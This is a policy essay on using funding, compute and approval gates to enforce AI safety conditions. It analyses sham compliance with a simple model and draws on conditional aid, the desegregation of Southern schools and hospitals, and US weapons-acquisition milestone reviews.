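# Budget and Funding Gates as a Way to Enforce AI Safety Policy

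## What a funding gate is and who can apply one to AI

A funding gate is a rule that withholds money, computing power or permission to proceed until the party that wants it meets a stated condition. Governments used such rules long before applying them to AI was considered. The US Congress pushed states towards a minimum drinking age of 21 by withholding a percentage of their highway money (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Funding Conditions*, 2026). Hospitals in the American South desegregated partly because Medicare and Medicaid money came with conditions (*The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions*, 2026). In AI, the resource might be a research grant, a government contract, hours on scarce chips, or a manager's permission to begin the next phase of a project. The condition is a safety requirement, such as passing a test or letting outsiders examine the system.

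Developers train an AI model by running a very large number of examples through a network of adjustable connections while an algorithm corrects the connections after mistakes. Training a model and running it afterwards both require computing power, or "compute", which means specialised chips and the software and infrastructure around them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so whoever controls the money or the chips can withhold something developers need.

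The companies that train the most capable general models, known as frontier developers, have also written conditions for themselves. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy tying what its models can do to the safeguards it must have in place. Companies began publishing these in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve had done so, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among them, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). (METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

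### The five parts of a gate

Suppose a state health department offers a small company $1 million to build a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines. The department pays $500,000 at signing and withholds the rest until the chatbot passes a safety test. The company is the recipient, the party that wants the resource.

The condition is what has to be true before the funder releases the money. Here pharmacists write 1,000 questions, and the chatbot may answer no more than five of them dangerously. The department has to settle this wording before it signs, because a funder can hardly enforce a condition it didn't write down. In 2023 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) gave public housing officials money to curb crime, which they could spend on security cameras. Some used the cameras to track tenants with facial recognition and to find lease violations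 that would justify evictions. Members of Congress demanded that HUD intervene, and it replied that the officials had broken no rules. The reply was correct, because the grant program banned neither other uses of the cameras nor their AI features (Bateyko and Levy, *One Bad NOFO?*, 2025). HUD then wrote a ban on automated surveillance into its future grants.

The evidence is whatever the company submits to show that it has met the condition. If the department accepts the company's own statement without an outside check, it is relying on self-attestation. Suppose the chatbot answers 1% of such questions dangerously, twice the permitted rate. It would still pass a single test of 1,000 fresh questions about 7% of the time, by luck. A company that ran ten such tests in private and submitted only the best result would pass about half the time, without reporting any false numbers. An outside tester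 who runs the test once and reports the result, whatever it is, lowers that chance back to 7%. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), a proposal about AI projects in the global South, asks funders to pay for independent evaluation out of the project's own budget and to secure publication by contract, before there are any findings that someone might want to suppress.

The gatekeeper is the person or body that decides whether the recipient has met the condition and releases the resource. In the example, the gatekeeper is a grants officer at the health department, who may know little about chatbots and may have promised colleagues a launch in spring. The Federation of American Scientists' *Blank Checks for Black Boxes*, a policy memo on AI in US federal grants, warns that reviewers without AI expertise can make poor funding decisions. Even a strict condition is a formality if the gatekeeper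 never refuses anyone, and the memo reports that agencies take money back over procedural lapses but "almost never withhold federal funds" when a grantee misses the substantive requirements.

The resource withheld is only the second $500,000, since the company already has the first. How hard the company will work for it depends on its outside option, meaning what it can still get if this gatekeeper refuses. A company has little to fear from the test if another investor is ready to put in the same sum, but much more if it has already hired engineers expecting the second payment.

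A waiver is a formal decision to release the resource even though the recipient has not met the condition. If the chatbot gives twelve dangerous answers, the department head might still pay because flu season is coming and the phone lines are full. That could be a defensible choice, and a gate with no waiver would stop good projects over trivial failures. The federal grant rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, likewise let US agencies make exceptions for individual grants unless a law forbids it. But a recipient who has already seen three waivers granted will reasonably expect another.

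### Four forms, by timing

The health department could have put its test somewhere other than the middle of the project. The federal grant rules, known as the Uniform Guidance, include a working example of each alternative.

An applicant must meet a condition of entry before it receives any money. Federal agencies must assess the risk an applicant poses before they make an award. They look at its finances, management systems, past performance, audit reports and ability to carry out the legal requirements. The health department could have required a passing test result with the application. That would have protected the whole $1 million, but it would have excluded any company that needed the money to build what was being tested.

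The invented grant has a milestone, which is a set point in a program at which someone must approve the next phase. Under the eCFR text, an agency can pay a fixed-amount grant in several parts, each triggered by a "milestone" or other event agreed in advance. An agency with doubts about a grantee can also withhold permission to start the next phase until the agency receives evidence of acceptable performance. Before imposing that condition, the agency must tell the grantee what the condition is, the reason for it, what would remove it, how long the grantee has, and how to ask for reconsideration. The agency must lift the condition promptly once the grantee has satisfied it.

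A continuing condition applies for as long as the funding lasts. When a federal grant spans several budget periods, funding for the later ones depends on satisfactory performance, compliance with the terms, and the availability of funds. This form suits AI products better than a single test, because a company can swap in a new model a month after passing. But it requires ongoing monitoring, and the Federation of American Scientists memo notes that audits of grantees typically focus on fraud and financial missteps. If an agency finds a breach that special conditions cannot fix, eCFR's *Remedies for noncompliance* allows it to withhold payments temporarily, refuse to cover the costs of the offending activity, suspend or end the grant, start proceedings to bar the grantee from other awards, or refuse further funds for the project.

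A funder can also demand repayment after a breach. A federal agency can disallow costs based on an audit done after the grant has closed, as long as it acts within the period for which the grantee must keep records. The grantee must then refund the money with interest. With repayment, nobody has to wait for a test, but the money may already be gone. In the chatbot case, a start-up that has spent its $1 million on salaries has nothing to give back. Bateyko and Levy point out that federal agencies rarely use their power to recover grant money from recipients who stray from the stated goals.

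### How a gate differs from a fine, a licence or a lawsuit

A health department can set a condition on a chatbot it funds by adding a clause to a grant agreement it was already going to sign, without a new law, a regulator or a lawsuit. To fine a company for an unsafe chatbot, a legislature must define an offence and a regulator must find and prove the breach. A licence goes further by forbidding the activity to everyone who lacks permission, and it requires a law and an office to issue permits. Liability needs no regulator, but it applies only after an injured patient sues and shows that the chatbot caused the harm.

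Funding gates also differ from other policy tools in cost. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a supply chain in which one provider sells access to an AI model and other firms build on it. In that model, audits and fines raise spending on safety at no extra public expense, but they cut the profits from adopting AI and so might slow adoption. Subsidies raise both safety spending and profits, but the regulator has to pay for them. A funding gate resembles a subsidy with a safety condition, except that the funder has usually already decided to spend the money for another purpose, such as a clinic or a research program, and adds the condition to that funding.

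However, a gate binds only those who want the resource. Lawyers have argued for decades over how much this matters, and *Conditional Spending* (McCoy and Friedman, 2000) describes two opposing views. One is that rewarding compliance is in effect the same as fining non-compliance. The other is that they differ because a recipient can turn down a grant and carry on as before, but nobody can turn down a fine. Which view fits a given case better seems to depend on how well the recipient could do without the grant. McCoy and Friedman observe that American states have come to rely so heavily on federal money that Congress can extract concessions from them. A profitable AI company with private investors is less dependent on government money.

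US courts consider a funding condition lawful partly because the recipient is free to refuse it. The Supreme Court compares the condition to a contract that the recipient must accept "knowingly and voluntarily", and in 2026 it applied this idea strictly. In *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety*, a prisoner sought damages from two prison officials personally under a law that applies to federally funded prisons. The Court ruled against him because the officials' employer, not the officials themselves, had accepted the money and its terms, according to the Congressional Research Service. The case was about religious freedom, but it also bears on AI funding. If a university accepts a grant with a safety condition, the company whose model it rents has apparently not agreed to that condition.

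### Who can gate whom

A legislature can gate its own government, usually with a spending fence, a clause in a law that bars an agency from spending part of its budget until it has done something. Congress can also withhold permission, as it did in 2026 for changes to the Uniform Guidance, the rulebook described above. On May 29 the White House's Office of Management and Budget and 41 other agencies and departments proposed to amend it, a plan that the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) summarises. County governments had serious concerns about the change, according to the National Association of Counties' *Congress passes short-term funding bill* (2026). Since September 2, a stopgap funding law has prohibited the budget office from finalising the rule before December 11, 2026, as NCUIH's *Congress Extends Government Funding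 Through December* (2026) reports. Strictly, this is a delay and not a gate, because the bar lifts on that date whether or not the budget office does anything. It would have been a gate if Congress had barred the rule until the office answered the counties' objections.

An agency can gate the contractors that sell to it and the grantees whose projects it supports. Outside defence and intelligence, US agencies have hardly used this power over grantees' AI. Bateyko and Levy collected 40,514 federal notices inviting grant applications between 2009 and 2024 and searched them for terms such as "machine learning". The search returned 633 notices, which they read by hand, keeping the 407 that either funded AI or encouraged grantees to use it. Only nine grant programs had any review criterion or condition specific to AI, so almost no agency had set an AI condition that it could later enforce. The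 count leaves out general terms that apply to every grant, such as civil rights law, which still bound the other grantees. Grants also tend to reach the users of AI more than its makers, since roughly 80% of federal grants go to state and local governments, according to Pasachoff, a legal scholar who studies funding cut-offs, in the *Yale Law Journal*.

Private funders can gate researchers in much the same way, without needing a statute. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* proposes conditions meant to work unchanged in a philanthropic grant, a development loan, a procurement contract or a national budget line. It addresses funders first on the grounds that they can act first.

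Suppliers of computing power can apply a gate to its users. A cloud company could ask a customer for proof of a safety test before a large training run, and a government that controls chip exports could ask the same of a foreign buyer. Chips suit a gate better than money does because a supplier can count them and partly see how they are used. Cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or only running one, as Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

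An AI company's leaders can gate their own research teams. Gan describes a developer's leaders dividing one stock of compute among research that makes models more capable, research that makes them safer, and service to customers. Anthropic, in its own filing, calls its compute "a single, fungible pool". Leaders who can move chips between teams can also withhold chips from a team until it meets a safety condition. They can control the work more quickly than any outsider, but they answer to the same shareholders as the teams they gate. Checking how the chips were used is also hard, because safety research and capability research can look alike and one can advance the other.

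### Work, paperwork or source of funds

Suppose the medicine chatbot fails its first test, with twelve dangerous answers. The company might retrain it until it gives only four, in which case the gate has changed the work. Or the company might leave the chatbot as it is, run the test repeatedly, and submit the one result that passes by luck. This is paper compliance, which means producing the documents a condition requires without changing the work. The company might also take $500,000 from an investor who never asks about the test instead, and patients would get the same chatbot.

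The health department would have trouble using its own files to tell these outcomes apart. The files would show a passing score whether the company retrained the chatbot or got a lucky test run. If the company walked away, the files would suggest that the gate had worked, because no second payment went to a chatbot that failed. To find out whether patients are any safer, somebody has to test the chatbot they actually use. The same question applies to every gate on AI, from a clause in a defence budget to a company's own stop rule, because each may change the work, the paperwork, or only the source of funds.

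## When the threat to withhold money changes behaviour

Whether the chatbot company retrains its model or keeps testing until it gets a lucky result depends on what each option costs and what the company expects the health department to do if it discovers the repeated testing.

### The recipient's choice

V is what the resource is worth to the recipient, and V0 is what the recipient's outside option is worth. Real compliance, meaning a change in the work that meets the condition, costs C. Paper compliance costs S, which is usually much less. The gatekeeper detects paper compliance with probability d and, if it does, withholds the resource with probability w. The two probabilities are separate because a gatekeeper may catch a recipient and pay it anyway.

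A recipient that complies for real gets the resource and bears the cost, so it ends up with V − C. A recipient that shams pays only S and usually gets the resource too, but with probability d × w it falls back on its outside option and loses the difference, V − V0. On average it ends up with V − S − d × w × (V − V0). Real compliance pays only if V − C is at least that large. Cancelling V from both sides leaves:

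C − S ≤ d × w × (V − V0)

The left side is the extra cost of doing the work over faking it, and the right side is the expected loss from faking it.

Suppose a payment is worth $100,000 to the company and its outside option is worth $40,000. Retraining the chatbot costs $15,000 and running private tests until one passes costs $3,000, so honest work costs $12,000 more. The department detects half of all shams.

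| w | V0 | Expected loss from a sham | Result of real compliance | Average result of a sham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 6 | 85 | 91 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 18 | 85 | 79 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 6 | 85 | 91 |

If the department withholds money after only a fifth of the shams it detects (w = 0.2), the company does better by faking. If w is 0.6, it does better by retraining, and the switch comes at 0.4. But if another investor offers the company a deal worth 80, faking is better at every value of w, because even withholding after every detected sham would impose an expected loss of only 10. The department would also have to detect more shams. Better detection is a poor substitute for a willingness to withhold. With w at 0.2 and the outside option back at 40, even perfect detection would raise the expected loss only to 12, which leaves the company indifferent between faking and retraining.

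The company can also turn the money down and keep its outside option. Real compliance is at least as good as refusal only if C is no more than V − V0. C is within that limit in all three rows. But even a gatekeeper that catches and punishes all sham compliance will lose the recipients for whom the condition costs more than the money is worth.

The model is simplified. It treats compliance as all or nothing, whereas many recipients do just enough to pass. It assumes an honest company never fails by bad luck. It gives the recipient a single decision-maker, although most governments and companies contain some people who want the change and others who don't. It omits lawsuits and lost reputation, which would make getting caught worse. The game also happens only once, so nobody learns from how the gatekeeper treated the last recipient. The most serious omission is probably the gatekeeper's own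 stake in the outcome, since the model treats w as a fixed number even though the gatekeeper usually wants the project too.

### Why gatekeepers often pay anyway

A threat to withhold money is easy to make, but once the recipient has failed, the health department has to choose between paying for a faulty chatbot and having none. Foreign aid has long had this problem. In 1980 the World Bank began making structural adjustment loans, which it released to governments in instalments in return for reforms such as smaller deficits, freer trade or the sale of state companies. Critics soon complained that the Bank released the instalments whether or not the reforms happened.

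Kilby (2021), in *The political economy of conditionality*, collects the usual explanations for why donors and lenders fail to enforce their conditions. In the Samaritan's dilemma, a donor that wants to help would rather give aid than withhold it, even if the government has broken its promises, and the government knows this. Loan officers also advance their careers by lending, and the World Bank may lend to a struggling country so that the country can repay its earlier loans. Each time a lender lets a broken condition pass, other borrowers come to expect the same treatment.

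Budget rules also encourage agencies to release money. Svensson (2006) explains in *The institutional economics of foreign aid* that an aid agency typically commits money to a country first and decides later whether to release it, when the money has no other use. Unspent funds may also lead to a smaller budget the next year. Svensson cites research on Sida, the Swedish aid agency, where many country departments paid out as much as 40% of the year's money in the last two months, compared with about 17% if spending had been steady. Only 2% of the staff in the same research said that promotions depended on how well a person's past projects had performed. US defence officials have similarly paid contractors bonus fees regardless of results.

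If committed money has no other use, the amount a donor pays out should not depend on what the recipient does. Svensson (2003), in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work*, tested this on about 200 structural adjustment programs and found no correlation between the share of the promised money that governments received during the reform period and whether they reformed. Svensson later called this evidence preliminary, but it fits w being close to zero.

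Dollar and Svensson (2000), in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, examined what predicts reform. They began with 272 World Bank loans completed between 1980 and 1995 and had nearly complete data for 182. The Bank's evaluation department, which answers to the board and not to management, judged that 36% of the programs had failed. The failed and successful loans were similar in average number of conditions (44 and 45) and average size ($153 million and $160 million). Supervision differed more, with Bank staff spending an average of 101 weeks on each failed loan and 69 on each successful one.

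Those raw figures could be misleading because the Bank sends more staff to programs already in trouble. To correct for this, Dollar and Svensson used differences in staffing that came from factors such as a country's region and population, which had no bearing on success once they had accounted for politics. After this correction, neither preparation nor supervision had a detectable effect, but domestic politics did. By their estimates, a newly elected government had about a 95% chance of carrying out its reforms, compared with about 65% for an unelected leader who had been in power for 13 years. Using political factors alone, they classified 75% of the programs correctly, a modest improvement on the roughly 64% they would have got right by guessing "success" every time.

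The Bank enforced its loan conditions weakly in Zambia. It approved four adjustment loans there in the 1980s, worth $212 million in total, and cancelled less than 2% of the money. Its evaluators rated three of the four loans as failures.

These results fit the model. If w is zero, the right side of the inequality is zero however many supervisors the Bank sends, and a government has reason to comply in earnest only if C is no greater than S. Reform is then no more of a burden than pretending to reform, most likely because the government wanted the reform anyway. So domestic politics should predict success, and the number of conditions shouldn't matter. A success rate of 64% is therefore weak evidence that the conditions achieved anything.

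Dollar and Svensson could not test whether the loans themselves caused reform, because every program in their data included a loan. Easterly (2004) examined that question for countries that received adjustment loans repeatedly. He used a statistical method meant to separate the effect of lending from the reasons for it, and found no positive effect on policies or growth.

Kilby's own study suggests that the Bank did enforce its conditions on some borrowers. It covers 97 countries with adjustment loans between 1984 and 2005, using inflation and exchange rates as stand-ins for compliance. Kilby counted a country as a friend of the United States if it sided with Washington more often on the UN votes that the State Department called important than on UN votes in general. Higher inflation went with smaller payments from the Bank among the other countries, but made no significant difference among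 the friends. Since friends made up 87% of the observations, this is compatible with Svensson's finding of no link overall. The evidence of enforcement therefore comes from the remaining 13%, and inflation is a crude measure of whether a government met the Bank's conditions.

As a remedy, Svensson proposed that a donor promise one sum to a group of countries and divide it according to how well each performed. Money withheld from one country would then go to another, which would give the donor a reason to withhold it. Recipients might collude, and managers who lost control over their country budgets would probably resist. But unlike adding conditions or supervisors, the scheme acts on w directly, and a funder with several AI grantees could use the same arrangement.

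### Southern schools

Most school districts in the American South did little to desegregate in the decade after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Brown v. Board of Education*. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 then barred federal money to districts that discriminated. A year later Congress created large new Title I grants for schools with poor children, which gave districts more money to lose if they stayed segregated. In 1966 the average district in the main study of the policy could receive $277 per pupil in 2007 dollars, about 17% of what it had been spending.

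Desegregation rose sharply in those years, but so did other pressures on the districts, including the threat of lawsuits. Cascio, Gordon and colleagues (2009), in *Paying for Progress*, used the grant formula to isolate the effect of the money. A district's grant was roughly its number of poor children multiplied by half the average spending per pupil in its state, so equally poor districts had more money at risk in high-spending states. The researchers compared the gap in desegregation between poor and rich districts in high-spending states with the same gap in low-spending states, using a sample of 916 districts in ten states.

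The grants led some districts to desegregate, but only a little. Cascio and colleagues called desegregation "token" if fewer than 2% of a district's Black pupils attended school with any white pupils. Each extra $100 per pupil reduced the chance of token desegregation by 8.4 percentage points and raised by 12.9 points the chance that the share was between 2% and 6%. Above 6%, the grants had no detectable effect. The federal rules varied with each district's starting point, but for many districts a share between 2% and 6% was probably enough to keep the grant. The size of the potential grants did not predict desegregation in 1964, before the program existed, so the formula probably did not just favour districts that were already willing to desegregate.

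Cascio and colleagues calculate that an average district would have needed $1,200 per pupil to move beyond token desegregation, more than four times the average grant. They still attribute about 36% of the shift away from tokenism between 1964 and 1966 to the grants, presumably because some districts needed much less.

Officials carried out the threat often enough for districts to take it seriously. By 1966 they had deferred or ended funding for over 20% of districts. In South Carolina, which has the most detailed records, every district that met the rules received its money on time, and officials deferred funds for about 28% of the districts that appeared to break them. In the model this puts d × w at about 0.28, close to the 0.3 in the second row of the table. This is a rough figure from one state, and a deferral is milder than a permanent loss, but it affects how to read the $1,200, which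 Cascio and colleagues treat as the price that districts put on segregation. A district that expected a 28% chance of losing its grant might hold out until the grant reached $1,200 even if it valued segregation at only about $340 per pupil.

Court orders cannot account for most of the early change, although they are the main rival explanation because about half of Southern districts eventually came under one. Fewer than 10% of the districts in the sample were complying through a court order by the autumn of 1966, and the sample excluded districts already under court supervision in 1964. Larger grants also made a court order less likely, by 6.6 percentage points per $100 in 1966 and by about 10 points in 1970.

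Some districts used the courts to escape the grant rules, because the federal education department accepted a final court order as proof of compliance. A federal appeals court remarked that many of the schools that did this "had not moved an inch toward desegregation". In 1966 the median district under a court order had 2.5% of its Black pupils in desegregated schools, compared with 5.6% for the median district without one. A district with a lenient order could therefore pretend to comply at almost no risk. Alabama's governor, George Wallace, weakened the threat in another way, by offering state money to districts that lost their federal grants. The researchers' results barely change when they leave Alabama out.

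Over the longer run, the courts achieved more than the grants did. After 1968 they demanded far more than a 6% share, while the Nixon administration stopped withholding funds from 1969, which took w to zero. *From Brown to busing* (Cascio, Gordon and colleagues, 2008) found that the districts with the strongest segregationist history had nearly caught up with the others by 1976, possibly because courts supervised more of them. The grant program still contributed to this change, because its guidelines gave judges a common standard. When the Supreme Court toughened its requirements in 1968, it drew directly on that year's version of the guidelines.

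### Southern hospitals

For years, many segregated hospitals had received federal construction grants under the Hill–Burton Act, and the government could not easily recover money it had already paid out (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In 1963 a federal appeals court ruled that two North Carolina hospitals with such grants had to desegregate, and the next year the Supreme Court let the ruling stand. The Civil Rights Act then extended this requirement to every recipient of federal funds. But "really almost nothing happened", the civil rights lawyer Michael Meltsner recalled in WHYY's *Medicare and the desegregation of health care*. As late as April 1966, federal officials estimated that only 25% of Southern hospitals complied (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2020, *The Federal Effort to Desegregate Southern Hospitals*).

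Medicare, the federal health insurance program for the elderly, was due to start on July 1, 1966. Hospitals had to be certified before they could receive any of its continuing payments. The government trained hundreds of inspectors to visit hospitals and check that they assigned patients to rooms and staff without regard to race. *Conditions of Participation* (Sanford, 2023) describes the "HEW shuffle", named after the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, in which some hospitals hid segregationist signs behind pictures and posed sham patients to make wards look integrated. Inspectors caught some of this with the help of local residents and hospital workers, who knew how the wards usually looked.

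The department needed hospitals for Medicare to work, so detection alone would not have been enough. A month before Medicare's launch, fewer than half of Southern hospitals had qualified. The department prepared to transport Medicare patients to federal facilities, which made it easier to refuse a hospital. President Johnson told hospital leaders at the White House that the administration would not give way. Stanford Medicine's *Desegregating hospitals* reports that Philip Lee, a federal health official, told reluctant administrators that "there's going to be no Medicare money if the hospital doesn't desegregate".

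By July 1 the department had judged more than 90% of hospitals nationally compliant, and more than 70% in the South. By November it had certified over 7,000 hospitals. Another 214 in the South chose to stay segregated and give up federal money, evidently because they considered integrating worse than losing the payments.

The evidence that money caused the change is less rigorous for hospitals than for schools, because it rests mostly on timing. A court ruling and a civil rights law had been in force for about two years with limited effect, and then the numbers jumped within three months. Some of the jump may reflect generous counting by a department that needed hospitals to sign up. But congressional investigators who studied four cities in 1972 found that overt discrimination had almost disappeared. They also found that five private hospitals in Atlanta and Birmingham had admitted a total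 of 442 white patients and 12 Black patients. Private hospitals routinely denied admitting rights to Black doctors, which in effect kept out their patients. A hospital with integrated wards could apparently keep its certificate while treating hardly any Black patients.

Inspection soon weakened. A few months after the certification drive, the government dissolved the office that had run it. The successor office relied heavily on complaints and made only about 300 site visits in 1971. A public health representative later told Congress that in the Mississippi Delta, hospitals with advance notice of a visit moved beds around to look integrated for a day or two.

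Anderson and colleagues also asked whether the campaign saved lives. They compared infant deaths from 1959 to 1973 across 403 counties in five Deep South states, using differences in when each county gained access to a certified hospital. They found no reduction in Black infant mortality. Their estimates are consistent with a fall of at most about 0.4 deaths per 1,000 births, less than 3% of the actual decline between 1965 and 1973. The most prominent earlier estimate, from Mississippi, was that hospital desegregation had saved thousands of Black infants, but it did not separate the effect of certification from a decline already under way. A weakness of the newer study is that it depends heavily on 68 counties, because Black mothers in the other 335 had access by 1967. Infant mortality is also only one measure of what patients gained. Still, the result suggests that hospitals could meet the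 condition without achieving everything its supporters hoped for.

### Which terms differed

The aid failures differ most clearly from the two desegregation cases in whether the funder actually withheld money. The World Bank seems to have been able to tell which programs were going wrong, since its staff spent extra time on them, but it kept paying. In 1966, officials withheld money from a fifth of Southern school districts and from every hospital without a certificate.

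The order of decisions probably helped. A hospital received nothing until officials approved it, so they could withhold money by doing nothing, whereas a World Bank manager had to stop a payment that the Bank had already promised. The Johnson administration also wanted desegregation as well as a working Medicare program, while a loan officer gained little from a borrower's reforms. When the administration changed, officials stopped enforcing the school condition although the law stayed the same, so a written power to withhold money is weak evidence of the value of w.

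The school condition also succeeded partly because it required little. A higher threshold would have raised C, and with the same grants and enforcement, fewer districts would have complied. Officials tightened the requirements over several years, so they could begin with a demand that many districts would accept. The model cannot represent that strategy because everything in it happens once.

Southern schools and hospitals mostly had poor outside options, apart from Wallace's offer in Alabama. A frontier developer with private investors is closer to the third row of the table, where honest work would not be the better choice even if the gatekeeper punished every sham it caught.

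## Milestone reviews in weapons buying

A company that builds nuclear missiles can sell them to almost no one but its own government, so its alternatives to a government contract are far worse than a frontier AI developer's. The US Department of Defense should therefore be well placed to set and enforce conditions. It plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion on its most expensive weapons, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the latest yearly review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Under the standard rules, officials release that money in stages, as each program shows it is ready for the next one. The conditions mostly concern cost and technical maturity, and autonomous weapons go through a separate review.

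Funding goes to both the contractor and the weapon's program office, a team inside one of the armed services. That team wants the weapon built, and it works in the same department as the gatekeeper.

### Milestones A, B and C

The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) describes three milestones for the largest programs. Approval at Milestone A allows a program to mature its technology and reduce its technical risks. Approval at Milestone B allows it to begin engineering and manufacturing development, in which the contractor turns a design into something a factory can build. Approval at Milestone C allows it to enter production. The official who grants these approvals is called the "milestone decision authority". For the most expensive or complex programs, this is typically the under secretary of defence for acquisition and sustainment.

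civic-source's *10 U.S.C. § 4251* requires the gatekeeper to ensure before Milestone A that there is enough information to justify starting, that the heads of the military service accept the trade-offs between cost, schedule and performance, and that there are sound plans for reaching the development phase. After Milestone C, the gatekeeper has 15 days to send Congress a brief summary report, according to the US Code on GovInfo, the government's online law library.

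Milestone B is the most consequential review. Before it, the program records its planned cost, schedule and performance as a baseline, and auditors measure later overruns against that plan. Historically, most cost growth has come in the phase after Milestone B. Until late 2024, the gatekeeper had to certify two things after a preliminary design review before approving Milestone B. The program had to have a high likelihood of accomplishing its mission, and its developers had to have demonstrated the technology "in a relevant environment", according to FindLaw's copy of the law as it stood in January 2024.

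That phrase comes from a nine-point scale of technology readiness levels. At level 3 or 4, engineers have shown that an idea or a component works in a laboratory. At level 6, they have shown that a prototype works in a relevant environment, such as a test chamber that imitates real conditions. At level 7, the prototype has worked in real conditions, and at level 9, the finished system has worked successfully in actual use. GAO considers a technology mature enough for product development at level 7, or at level 6 for satellites, because a realistic test of a satellite would have to take place in space. The old legal test was therefore one level below what GAO recommends for most weapons.

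Congress then loosened the test. In December 2024 it changed the heading of the Milestone B section from "certification required" to "factors to be considered", as the amendment notes on GovInfo show, and made a similar change for Milestone A. The approving official still has to consider whether the technology works, but no longer has to sign a statement that could later prove false. Congress also deleted a rule that budget documents must "prominently and clearly" flag any major program that had received a waiver at Milestone B, according to CustomsMobile's reprint of the notes. Members of Congress reading a budget will therefore find it harder to spot those programs.

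The department went further in November 2025 with a reform meant to deliver weapons faster. *Unleashing the Warfighting Acquisition System*, a commentary by people who helped shape the reform, describes new "portfolio acquisition executives" who oversee groups of related weapons and can shift effort between them. Approval of a program's strategy moves down to the lowest possible level, and the Secretary of Defense's office steps in only by exception. The commentary favours an 85% solution now over a perfect one years later. In a separate memo that month, the Secretary of Defense ordered the department to close its central system for setting weapons requirements.

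It is hard to predict how this will affect the gates. A portfolio executive who can move money to a better project has a reason to stop a bad one, much like the donor in Svensson's scheme for dividing aid among competing governments. A law passed in the same period gives these executives explicit authority to end a weapon's development. But the same executive is also responsible for delivering weapons quickly, and may be less willing than a distant official to send one back. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (June 2026) judged it too soon to see tangible results.

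### The law that presumes cancellation

Milestone reviews take place before a program moves to its next phase. A separate law, the Nunn-McCurdy Act, applies whenever a major program's cost per unit rises too far above its baseline. A program can breach the limit either because its total cost rises or because it spreads the same fixed costs over fewer weapons.

| Type of breach | Growth over the current baseline | Growth over the original baseline |
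|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% or more | 30% or more |
| Critical | 25% or more | 50% or more |

Exceeding the threshold in either column counts as a breach. After a significant breach, the department only has to notify Congress. After a critical breach, it must end the program unless the Secretary of Defense certifies that the program should continue.

The original act, passed in 1982 after large overruns on the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile, was much weaker. It required only a report, and Congress hoped that bad publicity would force officials to act. Senator John Tower had compared an earlier version to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks", as the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* recounts. For over two decades, the department could also avoid a breach by revising the baseline. Congress ended this in 2006 by adding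 the comparison with the original baseline, which put 11 programs that had looked compliant in breach.

The presumption of cancellation dates from 2009. To override it, the secretary must certify that the program is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would do the job, that the new cost estimates are reasonable, that the program is a higher priority than the programs that will lose funding to pay for it, and that its managers can control costs. This certification works as a waiver, and the department that wants the weapon makes all five judgments, although its own cost-assessment office must review the estimates.

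Even after certifying a program, the department must restructure it to address the causes of the overrun, withdraw its most recent milestone approval, and grant a new one before the program can sign contracts freely again. Since 2012, a program has been able to keep its milestone approval if the breach came mainly from a strategic decision to buy fewer units. The Small Diameter Bomb shows why Congress might want that exception. The department nearly halved its order because it needed fewer bombs. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the program's unit cost still rose 17% because the development costs were spread over a smaller order.

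### How many breaches end in cancellation

GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) counted 74 breaches in 47 programs from 1997 to 2009. Eighteen programs breached more than once, and one satellite program did so four times. The Department of Defense declined to recertify only two of the 47, a Navy missile-defence system and the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter.

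The Congressional Research Service counted 37 breaches from 2007 to 2015, of which 24 were critical. It attributes four cancellations since 2001 to the act: the two that GAO identified, the VH-71 presidential helicopter, and a family of Army vehicle radios. In its *Fact Sheet*, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight compares these four cancellations with the 37 breaches and calls the process "box-checking". The comparison is slightly off because the Navy cancellation happened in 2001, before the period began, and 13 of the 37 breaches were only significant ones, which never carried a threat of cancellation. A fairer count for those years is three cancellations out of 24 critical breaches, or one in eight. Even that may overstate the act's effect, since GAO thought it unclear whether the breach led to the VH-71's cancellation.

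If a critical breach counts as a detected failure, w, the chance that the gatekeeper withholds the resource after detecting a failure, was about 0.13. The comparison is loose because programs that survive must still restructure. But 0.13 is low for a law that cancels programs by default, and that default seems to have made little difference, since only two of the four cancellations came after Congress introduced it.

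Programs also found ways around the threshold. The Marine Corps cut a planned purchase of AH-1Z attack helicopters from 105 to 58, and the program manager reportedly said this was to avoid a critical breach. A smaller order usually raises the unit cost, so the cut presumably removed the most expensive aircraft. Averaging costs across a program can also hide an overrun. By 2016 the estimated procurement costs of the first two Ford-class aircraft carriers had grown by 22.9% and 24.0% since the 2008 budget, but the program as a whole had not breached the limits.

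The process is also slow. The secretary's certification can come up to 255 days after a manager has good reason to believe that a critical breach has occurred, or later if the budget calendar delays it. More than half of the breaches from 2007 to 2015 came after production had begun, when much of the money had been spent and a redesign would have been expensive.

### The Sentinel missile

The largest recent test of the act is the Sentinel, a nuclear missile that Northrop Grumman is developing to replace the Minuteman III, which has been in service since 1970. The Sentinel entered development in 2020, and in January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that the cost per missile had risen by at least 37%, from $118 million to $162 million in 2020 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). This was a critical breach, so the law presumed cancellation.

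The department finished its review that July and let the program continue. By then it estimated the total cost at about $141 billion, even for a modified version. POGO puts the overall increase at 81%. William LaPlante, the under secretary responsible, certified that the missile was critical to national defence but rescinded its Milestone B approval, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM to Have First Launch in 2027*.

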